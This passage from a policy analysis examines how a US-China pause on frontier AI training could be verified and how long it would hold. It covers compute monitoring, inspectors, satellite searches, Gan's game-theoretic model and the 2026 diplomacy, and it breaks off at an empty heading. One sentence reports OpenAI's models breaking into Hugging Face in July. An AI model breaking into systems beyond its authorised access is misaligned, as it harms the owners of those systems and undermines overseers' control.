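Monitors could watch the data that chips exchange instead of repeating the chips' work. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices vetted by both sides that intercept traffic between chips to compare it with the declared job. Some versions would fit existing hardware, but the strongest need redesigned equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring only the link between a whole cluster and the outside world. Both sides would need to trust far less equipment, but inspectors would still have to interpret the raw evidence.

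Another option is to make large training runs impractical by limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. If each chip wrote 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the group would send out about half a megabyte a second. In ordinary training, the groups would have to exchange updates for every parameter. For a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes and would take about 45 days at that rate. This limit needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code.

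Bandwidth limits work less well against reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of this work is inference, which needs little communication, and concludes that current prototypes for confining chips to inference would probably be ineffective. Developers can also compress their updates or exchange them less often. The limits are therefore better suited to stopping large pretraining runs than to stopping all improvement.

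Security features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence of compliance, by allowing only approved software to run and keeping a confidential log of what each chip did. But both governments would have to trust the manufacturer. Beijing has little reason to trust features designed by Nvidia, and Washington would have little reason to trust Huawei's.

A separate device beside each chip might avoid this problem. Scher and Thiergart describe one that can save snapshots of the chip's memory and sits in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, on 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville) found in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools were still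 not ready to deploy. The engineering estimate may have been sound but assumed more effort than the work has received. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) calls the people building such tools "a small group of engineers".

### Inspectors, evaluators and whistleblowers

Human inspectors can judge questions that machines cannot, such as whether an experiment counts as AI research. Foreign inspectors inside an AI company could read, but not change, its internal messages, code, work logs and records of compute use, an approach AI Frontiers calls whole-lab inspection. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, so much of the evidence exists. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute, question the staff responsible, and have AI agents read the rest of the logs for signs of a violation.

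The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would have similar access but would work for independent organisations such as METR. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has already committed to this, so it is one of the few methods here that a company could have running within months. It would reassure Beijing very little, though, because METR is an American organisation that Anthropic invited in. A Chinese evaluator at DeepSeek would reassure Washington just as little. Evaluators could still work out what an outsider needs to see, and governments could then write that access into an agreement.

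Baker and colleagues say that interviews and whistleblower programmes are simple, have precedents and need little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people know, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. A government would choose loyal staff for a secret project, and AI agents will let it use fewer of them.

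Beijing would also learn more from these methods than Washington would. A Chinese engineer who reports a violation risks much more than an American one, who can talk to journalists or members of Congress. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but say it is unclear how effective such programmes are. Foreign intelligence services would provide some of the missing information, as they would without an agreement.

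### Searching for undeclared chips

Satellite images can reveal large data centres but rarely small ones. In a small test, a computer program described by Koopmanschap and Barten identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Large sites are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. The equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better than published research suggests.

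Chinese chips would make a site easier to spot, because they need more power for the same work. At the 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent assumed earlier for Chinese hardware, a 10-megawatt site would hold the equivalent of only 5,000 H100s.

Inspectors could also use electricity records to search for data centres. Unlike most buildings, data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. American officials have identified 137 mining sites in the United States, totalling more than 10 gigawatts of capacity, so Chinese inspectors would have many false alarms to check. American inspectors would depend on Chinese utilities to report their data honestly. Either country can use satellites without the other's permission, but it would need permission to fly aircraft in the other's airspace.

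None of these methods is certain to find a site that a government deliberately hides. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. A site in that range could break MIRI's cap in seven hours to three days and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in one to nine and a half months. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal clusters on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build them large enough to train frontier models.

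Inspectors need to be able to visit suspicious sites. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a site that the other has not declared. A government might refuse even if the site has no AI chips, for example because it is a military base. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, which would at least stop a government from delaying indefinitely.

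If inspectors were equally thorough in both countries, compliance would be harder to verify in the United States than in China, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute by Parrack's estimate. Suppose inspectors accounted for 99% of the chips on each side. American cloud companies own 16 million H100-equivalents, so the missing 1% would be 160,000, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 days if someone brought them together. The same run would take 107 days on the missing 1% of the 2.7 million that Chinese companies use. Better American records partly make up for this, but Beijing would have good reason to demand a more accurate count from the United States than it offered in return.

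### Whether crude inspection is enough

The research partly supports both AI Frontiers, which would send inspectors now, and the sceptics, who would wait for tamper-proof tools that also protect trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart found that most verification methods needed years of development, but that more physical access could often replace the missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances. According to the report, governments would be able to check compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special monitoring hardware.

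How well compliance could be checked depends partly on the agreement. Inspectors could verify today that large, declared data centres had stopped, or that a company was not using most of its chips for one enormous run. They could not verify MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP while data centres kept serving customers. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and two thousand chips would do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, four times the cap. David expects that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would later let them reopen.

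AI Frontiers is too confident that cheating by governments would be caught. It says an unapproved training run would be about as easy to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That seems fair for an ordinary company whose government wants the agreement to work, since dozens of employees would have to tell the same lie and the records from several logging systems would have to match it. It is less convincing if the government itself runs a secret project elsewhere. AI Frontiers relies on chip records to rule this out, and those records are weakest for China, where the number of smuggled chips is uncertain by more than a million.

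However, this is a poor reason to wait for better devices. A tamper-proof monitor on a declared chip cannot reveal an undeclared one, so hidden sites would remain the largest gap even with perfect devices. Better records would do more to close that gap, and governments can start on them now. If inspectors tracked all new chip production, a secret project would be limited to the chips it had when the agreement began, which would wear out and fall behind newer ones.

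### Secrecy and the lesson of arms control

The main drawback of crude inspection is that inspectors learn what the companies know. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little, because staff already move between laboratories and post breakthroughs where many colleagues can read them, and the laboratories cannot keep out state hackers. That is probably true of general methods, but less so of model weights, customers' data and weaknesses in a company's own defences, which an inspector with broad access might come across. Giving inspectors access also creates new accounts and devices that a third party could hack.

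The United States would lose more AI secrets through inspection than China would, because its companies are ahead. A Chinese company seven months behind, the average lag, could do 2.8 times as much with the same chips if it learned all of the American companies' methods. It could not use most of that advantage while an agreement limited training, but it could use all of it immediately if the agreement collapsed. American companies would therefore worry most about inspection if they expected the agreement to be short. China would have other secrets to protect, including its factories' failure rates and the routes used to smuggle in chips.

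Privacy-preserving tools would reduce these losses. For instance, two governments could test a model inside a protected area of a chip that runs only code both have approved, so that neither sees the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government. Baker and colleagues add that monitoring could concentrate information and power. They want several parties to approve any enforcement action, and this approval matters most for devices that can also switch chips off.

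Nuclear arms control is a useful precedent, though a narrower one than AI Frontiers suggests. AI Frontiers notes that Russian and American inspectors spent more than two decades visiting each other's bases to count warheads by hand. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Reading a laboratory's messages and code is much more like studying the design, so the precedent supports counting chips and measuring power more strongly than whole-lab inspection. New START also allowed each side only 18 inspections a year, because missiles are large and few, whereas a register of AI sites could run to thousands. And unlike a missile, which has only one use, the same chip can answer a shopper's question or train a frontier model.

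The 1974 limit on nuclear tests is a closer parallel to a cap on training. It did not take effect until 1990, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure explosions. In 1988 they held a Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping later agreements. Rivals can evidently develop measuring methods together before they trust each other, although this experiment came 14 years after the two countries agreed to the limit.

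Some groundwork for a similar effort on AI exists. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check and develop tools that both sides trust. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. In a small first joint experiment, each country could train a published open-weight model in one of its data centres, using ordinary chips. The other country's engineers would then try to work out what the chips had done, using power use, network traffic and sample re-runs. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model or method.

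## How long an agreement could hold as Chinese computing power grows

A country that keeps buying chips during a pause could later use them to break it, even if inspectors have counted every one. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project could go. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long two governments would find such an agreement worth keeping. The estimate in its main example is 18.9 months, much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, but it depends heavily on numbers that Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose for illustration.

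### Catching a leader that has stopped

Gan measures AI capability on a scale that starts at 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading country gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The pause begins at 0, so month 0 means whenever AI reaches that level. The follower's progress per month is

*a* × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^*B* + δ × (*F* − *B*)

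where *F* is the leader's capability, *B* is the follower's and *t* is the number of months since the start.

The first part is the follower's own research. Its speed starts at a level set by *a* and doubles every year as the country installs more chips, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. Research also speeds up tenfold as the follower's models improve from 0 to 1, because better models do more of the research. The second part is diffusion. Each month, the follower closes a fixed share δ of the gap by learning from the leader, 10.6% in the main example. The follower therefore gains less from diffusion as it catches up, and nothing once it has drawn level.

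This is why a six-month lead can last a year after the leader stops. Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. To keep pace from six months behind, the follower must gain 16.7 points a month, about 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. If the leader stops, the gap at first closes at that rate. Once the gap has shrunk to 50 points, diffusion adds only 6.6 points a month and the follower's total gain falls to 10. With 10 points left, it gains 4.7 a month, mostly from its own research. The first half of the gap takes less than four months to close, and the second half takes more than eight. In general, catch-up takes ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* is the ratio of the follower's gains from diffusion to those from its own research when the leader stops, here about 3.9.

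The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model, however. Gan took it and a six-month lead from the AI Futures Project's estimates, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, which includes accelerating research, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. In the simplified version, that share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead, and nobody has measured the true share.

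Scher and colleagues thought an American pause might provide only about six months. A follower would catch up in that time if copying helped it as much near the end as at the start. The actual time is probably between the two figures, since the follower could still distil the leader's released models.

### What a longer pause is worth

In Gan's simulations, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27% if both countries pause for 12 months. But a joint pause can last longer without the follower taking the lead, and the risk falls to about 7% if it lasts 24 months and 2.3% if it lasts 36.

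These low figures depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale also removes the danger from the other country's AI, for example by building defences against it. Without that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% risk, because the second country still has to finish developing its own AI and has done less safety research.

In the simulations, some domestic rules raise the worldwide risk of catastrophe if China keeps racing. A cap on monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%. Making researchers use older models, as the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would, raises the worldwide chance to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most when its models are already very capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage. The group's other proposal, under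 which the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety, lowers the worldwide chance to 41%.

### When both governments would keep an agreement

Gan treats the agreement as a game. Both countries have agreed to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. At each review date, each decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. These are the payoffs for either country before it pays for monitoring:

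| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The numbers come from a calculation in which survival is worth 1 point and strategic control 4. The two countries split the points for control equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5 points. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both advance and end up with 1.0 each.

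Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. If the other country discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. When the follower cheats, the time available for discovery, called the response window, is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. If inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when this chance reaches 32%, because the expected payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the same as for complying. With a 12-month window, that requires a rate of 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

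Each country will spend no more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5 points. Gan assumes that a rate of one discovery a month takes 27 points of monitoring, so neither country will support a rate above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. At that rate, the chance of discovery reaches the 32% needed to deter cheating after 6.89 months, which is the critical window. If the real window is shorter, deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth. If it is longer, an agreement is possible, but both governments will still race if each expects the other to.

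Deterrence is also a low standard, because a country that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, Washington would need six times as much monitoring, which is about three and a half times the most either country would pay for at the start of the pause.

### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, the capability gap stays the same, and so does the help the follower would get from diffusion. But the follower keeps adding chips, so its own research could go twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. A secret project that starts later therefore takes less time to catch up.

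| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Discovery rate needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the agreement would be worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing. A fixed inspection standard also fails as catch-up time shrinks. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret project are fast enough at the start of the pause, but they would find a project begun at month 12 only after it had overtaken the leader.

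Cheaper monitoring would prolong the agreement the most. If monitoring cost half as much, both countries would keep the agreement until month 31.8, when too little time would remain for a secret project to catch up before the planned end of the pause. They would never sign if it cost twice as much.

The two countries could also commit to equal safety research. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk during cooperation by about a third, from 10% to 6.8%. The agreement would then be worth more to both, cheating would be less tempting and the critical window would fall to 5.44 months, so cooperation could last until month 25.5. This assumes that checking the research adds little to the cost of monitoring. The benefit disappears if that cost rises by 27%.

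### How much depends on the assumptions

The values that Gan gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. How long the agreement lasts also depends heavily on the equal split of control. If the leader expected to win 55% of control in an open race, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60%, it would last until month 2.9. The United States has about nine times China's compute, so such an expectation would not be surprising.

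The example probably overstates the cost of monitoring. At the start of the pause, monitoring costs each country 0.86 points, more than the 0.6 points it saves by not developing AI. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and inspectors and cameras would cost far less. But Gan counts only the resources monitoring uses. Both governments may worry more about the secrets inspectors could learn, and if those were included, the estimate might be right or even too low.

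Gan also assumes that the window for discovering a secret American advance stays at 12 months, however long the pause has lasted. But American companies would be adding chips too, which could shorten the window. If it did, and if 12 months of full-speed progress would give the United States a decisive lead, the agreement would last until month 12.4. If a decisive lead required going all the way from 0 to 1, the agreement would still last until month 18.9.

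It is also unclear whether overtaking a paused leader would be decisive. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would move ahead for a while, but the leader would still reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. The main example therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a country could use it to launch a crippling cyberattack.

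The assumption about compute growth is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months, not every six. It puts growth at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. These figures cover sales rather than the total stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate, as it did in the first months of 2026. The record for a single data centre has doubled faster, every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

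Slower growth would give the agreement more time. Refitting Gan's equations to a nine-month doubling time, with the other assumptions unchanged, moves the last date from month 18.9 to about month 27. Gan finds that a three-month doubling time moves it to month 10.9.

### Chinese investment during a pause

China's own compute matters more for American security than the world total does, and it probably grows more slowly. If China added a million H100-equivalents a year to the 2.7 million its companies now use, its stock would take more than two and a half years to double. Even if the stock doubled every year, a secret Chinese project that began 27 months into the pause would need about nine months to catch up.

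However, the main example starts with too little Chinese research. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would make it. China has about 11% of America's. Gan varies this by giving the follower more research of its own and less diffusion, while keeping it six months behind:

| Follower's research speed relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Agreement lasts until month |
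|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 | never |

If China had a ninth of America's compute and put the same share of it into research, its research speed would be about a third of America's, because speed in Gan's formula depends on the square root of compute. The agreement would then last between 2.5 and 8 months. If Chinese companies put only 15% to 30% of their compute into training and research, against the 50% Gan assumes for the leader, their speed would be 0.18 to 0.26 of America's, and the agreement would end between month 8 and month 18.9. Scattered and incompatible chips would reduce China's speed further.

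If the US and China had equal compute, deterring China would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would agree to it at Gan's price. At half that price, the critical window is 3.45 months, so even countries with equal compute could start an agreement. Chinese investment before a pause therefore affects how long the pause can last as much as investment during the pause does. Very large Chinese chip purchases would give Washington a reason to leave the agreement even if Beijing had kept every promise.

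In Gan's equation, if a freeze on chip purchases kept Chinese compute at its starting level, a secret project would need about 15 months to catch up, whether it began in the first month of the pause or the thirtieth. The freeze would have to cover American companies too, because they add many more chips than Chinese companies do and Beijing also needs time to respond to a secret project.

A chip freeze would do little without rules limiting capability research. The compute needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year. Treated as extra compute, that exceeds the fourfold yearly growth in Gan's example, so the window could shrink faster than in the table even with no new chips. The comparison is crude because a pause on capability research would slow these gains, though only as far as the rules on research held.

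China could also switch chips it already has to research. If its companies use 15% to 30% of their compute for research and switched the rest to it, their research would speed up by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6. In Gan's example, new chips would take 10 to 16 months to produce the same speedup. Beijing could make the switch on the first day of a breakout, but it would have to cut off millions of users, and people would notice.

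Better protection of American methods would also lengthen the window. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of China's research capacity raises it only to 13.3. Diffusion has the larger effect largely because of the assumption that China gets most of its progress from it. If China's own research contributes more than assumed, as the compute figures suggest, its access to chips would also be more important.

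### After a detected breach

A government that found a violation would probably begin with a warning, asking for an explanation, demanding an inspection and checking whether the missing chip time was an accounting error. Real inspectors would raise false alarms, although Gan assumes that every discovery is genuine, and a warning does little harm if the alarm is false. But warnings take time, and a country that had cheated would have a strong incentive to prolong the discussion. Gan's last date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if one month passes between the discovery and the restart, and to month 10.9 if two months pass.

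The next option is to resume development, which is the only response in Gan's game. The threat is credible there because restarting recovers strategic control worth 1.2 points and loses 0.8 points to spending and added risk. But the threat becomes less credible the more dangerous a government thinks AI is. If Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the simulations, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join in. A race becomes safe enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat works from the first day, but the agreement is worth so little that it ends almost immediately.

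The United States could restart capability research at less than full speed. In the main example, it could stay ahead by putting less than 1% of its compute into this research, because China gains less from diffusion as it catches up. If China's own research ran at a third of American speed, the share needed would be about 6%. A limited restart would be less dangerous and therefore more credible, though Gan's game does not include this option. But it might not stay limited, because the unused compute would be what the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder".

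Sanctions carry less risk of escalation but act slowly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans. Washington already restricts chip sales to China, so a threat to tighten the rules would be credible. But a secret project would mostly use chips that China already had. If it began at month 12 and all new supplies stopped immediately, its catch-up time in Gan's model would rise only from 8.6 months to about 10.4. China supplies hardly any of the AI chips that American companies use, so Beijing would have to threaten other trade.

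Sabotage could work faster, and the draft treaty also allows members to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence if other measures fail. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss a wider strategy called mutually assured AI malfunction, in which countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Such sabotage can range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They consider deterrence more promising than a race because it slows both sides, but warn that it could lead to military escalation.

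*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out what would make such a threat credible. Each country must know which activities would provoke an attack, and its rival must be able to detect them, have the means to stop them and be willing to use those means. Security at AI projects would have to be good enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for a rival government to get in. The report expresses doubt that governments would develop the methods in time or that their leaders would order an attack.

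The threat could also become more dangerous with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may improve surveillance and computer security until covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer work. That would leave only missile strikes, and two nuclear powers would have to decide whether to bomb each other's data centres. A strike also requires knowing where the chips are. If a whistleblower revealed a secret project but inspectors couldn't locate it, the only targets would be declared data centres that may have broken no rules.

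## What terms Washington and Beijing could accept

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Any stricter deal would have to give Beijing a reason to accept limits while it is behind, and Washington a reason to risk its lead.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as the two risks the leaders should discuss, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. The leaders promised a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting made discussion of AI more pragmatic.

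Reports that the two countries signed an AI safety pact in May or June are probably wrong. In September, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) said that official AI safety talks had stopped for two years and that the governments had only said they would resume them. Later that month, both governments also presented their AI dialogue as new.

The preparations took place within the trade talks. On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to discuss trade, and their teams also discussed AI (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the eight results. The countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a communication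 channel for AI incidents.

The American version, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump prefers that term for all AI, so the name does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that neither government has explained which incidents would justify using the channel. It is unclear, for instance, whether OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face in July would have counted.

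*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as scheduling the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as scheduling it "in November 2026". There is no clear evidence that it took place. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States had begun the dialogue, but Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026) reports from the same speech that the countries were still establishing it. The governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen nine days later as the exchange, but neither described it that way.

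After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither point is in the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

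| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Guardrails (November) | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | Communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks |
| Military AI (November) | Humans involved in any major operation | Only a general call to keep AI under human control |

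The two November accounts are compatible, but Beijing has not publicly confirmed the American one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. If the understanding holds, it extends a 2024 agreement that a human, not an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Promises about who controls weapons do not slow the training of AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that the 2024 agreement is not a template for limits on AI development, which Beijing is far less likely to accept.

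### What each government has rejected

Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry both dismissed calls for a slowdown on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. Trump posted that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that "whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance. He also called for open and inclusive development of AI, so he was objecting more to the American debate than to safety rules.

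Xi and Trump both accept the idea of safeguards, though they describe it differently. Xi urged Trump to keep AI under human control when they met at the White House, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump later told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," but said he did not want regulation to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he said he would not allow strong regulations that suppressed AI.

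Of the two, Xi sounds more favourable to a safety agreement. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA, whom Forlini quotes, thinks Xi wants a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety". But general statements about human control commit Beijing to little. In July China launched its own international AI cooperation body, which Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) describes as an alternative to joining a Western-led slowdown. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that China needs no American permission "to accelerate or decelerate its AI investments". If he is right, Beijing might slow down for its own reasons but would be reluctant to be seen doing so at Washington's request.

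### The containment charge

Amodei asks for a slowdown and for tighter controls on chips, smuggling and rented computing power, because he fears advanced AI in authoritarian hands and thinks a larger American lead would allow a longer slowdown. Qi reports that Amodei told CBS his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to remarks Stan quotes from the state newspaper Global Times. Stan observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down". He says each company wants the others to slow down while it continues at the same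 pace.

Two months after Ma's prediction, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. That made the prediction wrong in the narrow sense, but the delay probably changed few minds in Beijing.

The containment charge fits Amodei's proposal better than it fits American policy. He openly wants to widen the American lead, and a slowdown that left the controls in place would help preserve it. The Trump administration supports the controls but rejects the slowdown. A government that wanted to use a slowdown to hold China back would be unlikely to reject one, though the Chinese experts in Qi's article treat the two positions as the same strategy. Beijing still has good reason to be suspicious of American policy. Washington announced its latest chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the day after the meeting Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their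 lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Chinese advisers have another reason to be wary of arms control. The Townhall columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart answered. On this view, a stronger rival can use arms control while it wins.

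### Why Beijing would resist a freeze

An agreement that froze AI at present levels would leave China with weaker models and far less compute. Whether Beijing would accept depends on what it expects to happen otherwise. Gan's illustrative values, in which survival is worth 1 point and strategic control 4, allow a rough calculation. Suppose China expects a share *q* of control from a race that carries a risk *R* of catastrophe, and a share *s* from a deal. The race is worth (1 − *R*)(1 + 4*q*) − 0.8 to China and the deal 0.9(1 + 4*s*) − 0.2. These are the smallest shares for which China would prefer the deal:

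| China's expected share of control in a race | If a race carries a 40% risk | 20% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | any share | 7% | 13% |
| 50% | 8% | 25% | 33% |
| 70% | 22% | 43% | 53% |

If a freeze divided control in proportion to compute, China would get 10% to 14%. A government that expected only 30% from a race could accept that almost regardless of how dangerous it thought the race was. One that expected 50% would accept only if it thought a race very dangerous. The calculation leaves out cheating and the cost of inspections, and no government thinks in such exact terms. But it shows why growing Chinese investment makes a freeze harder for Beijing to accept: each year of growth gives it more reason to think it could do better by waiting, while evidence that AI is dangerous makes a freeze more acceptable.

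Chinese companies cannot recover the money they have already spent on data centres, with or without a deal, so in principle Beijing should care only about what the data centres can still earn. A deal that shut them down would eliminate that income, but most of it would remain if they could keep serving customers. Beijing would therefore probably insist that a deal leave inference unrestricted and, as Chinese AI services grow, let companies install more chips to serve customers. Washington would find the second demand harder to accept, because the same chips could later train models.

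### Threatening to throttle China

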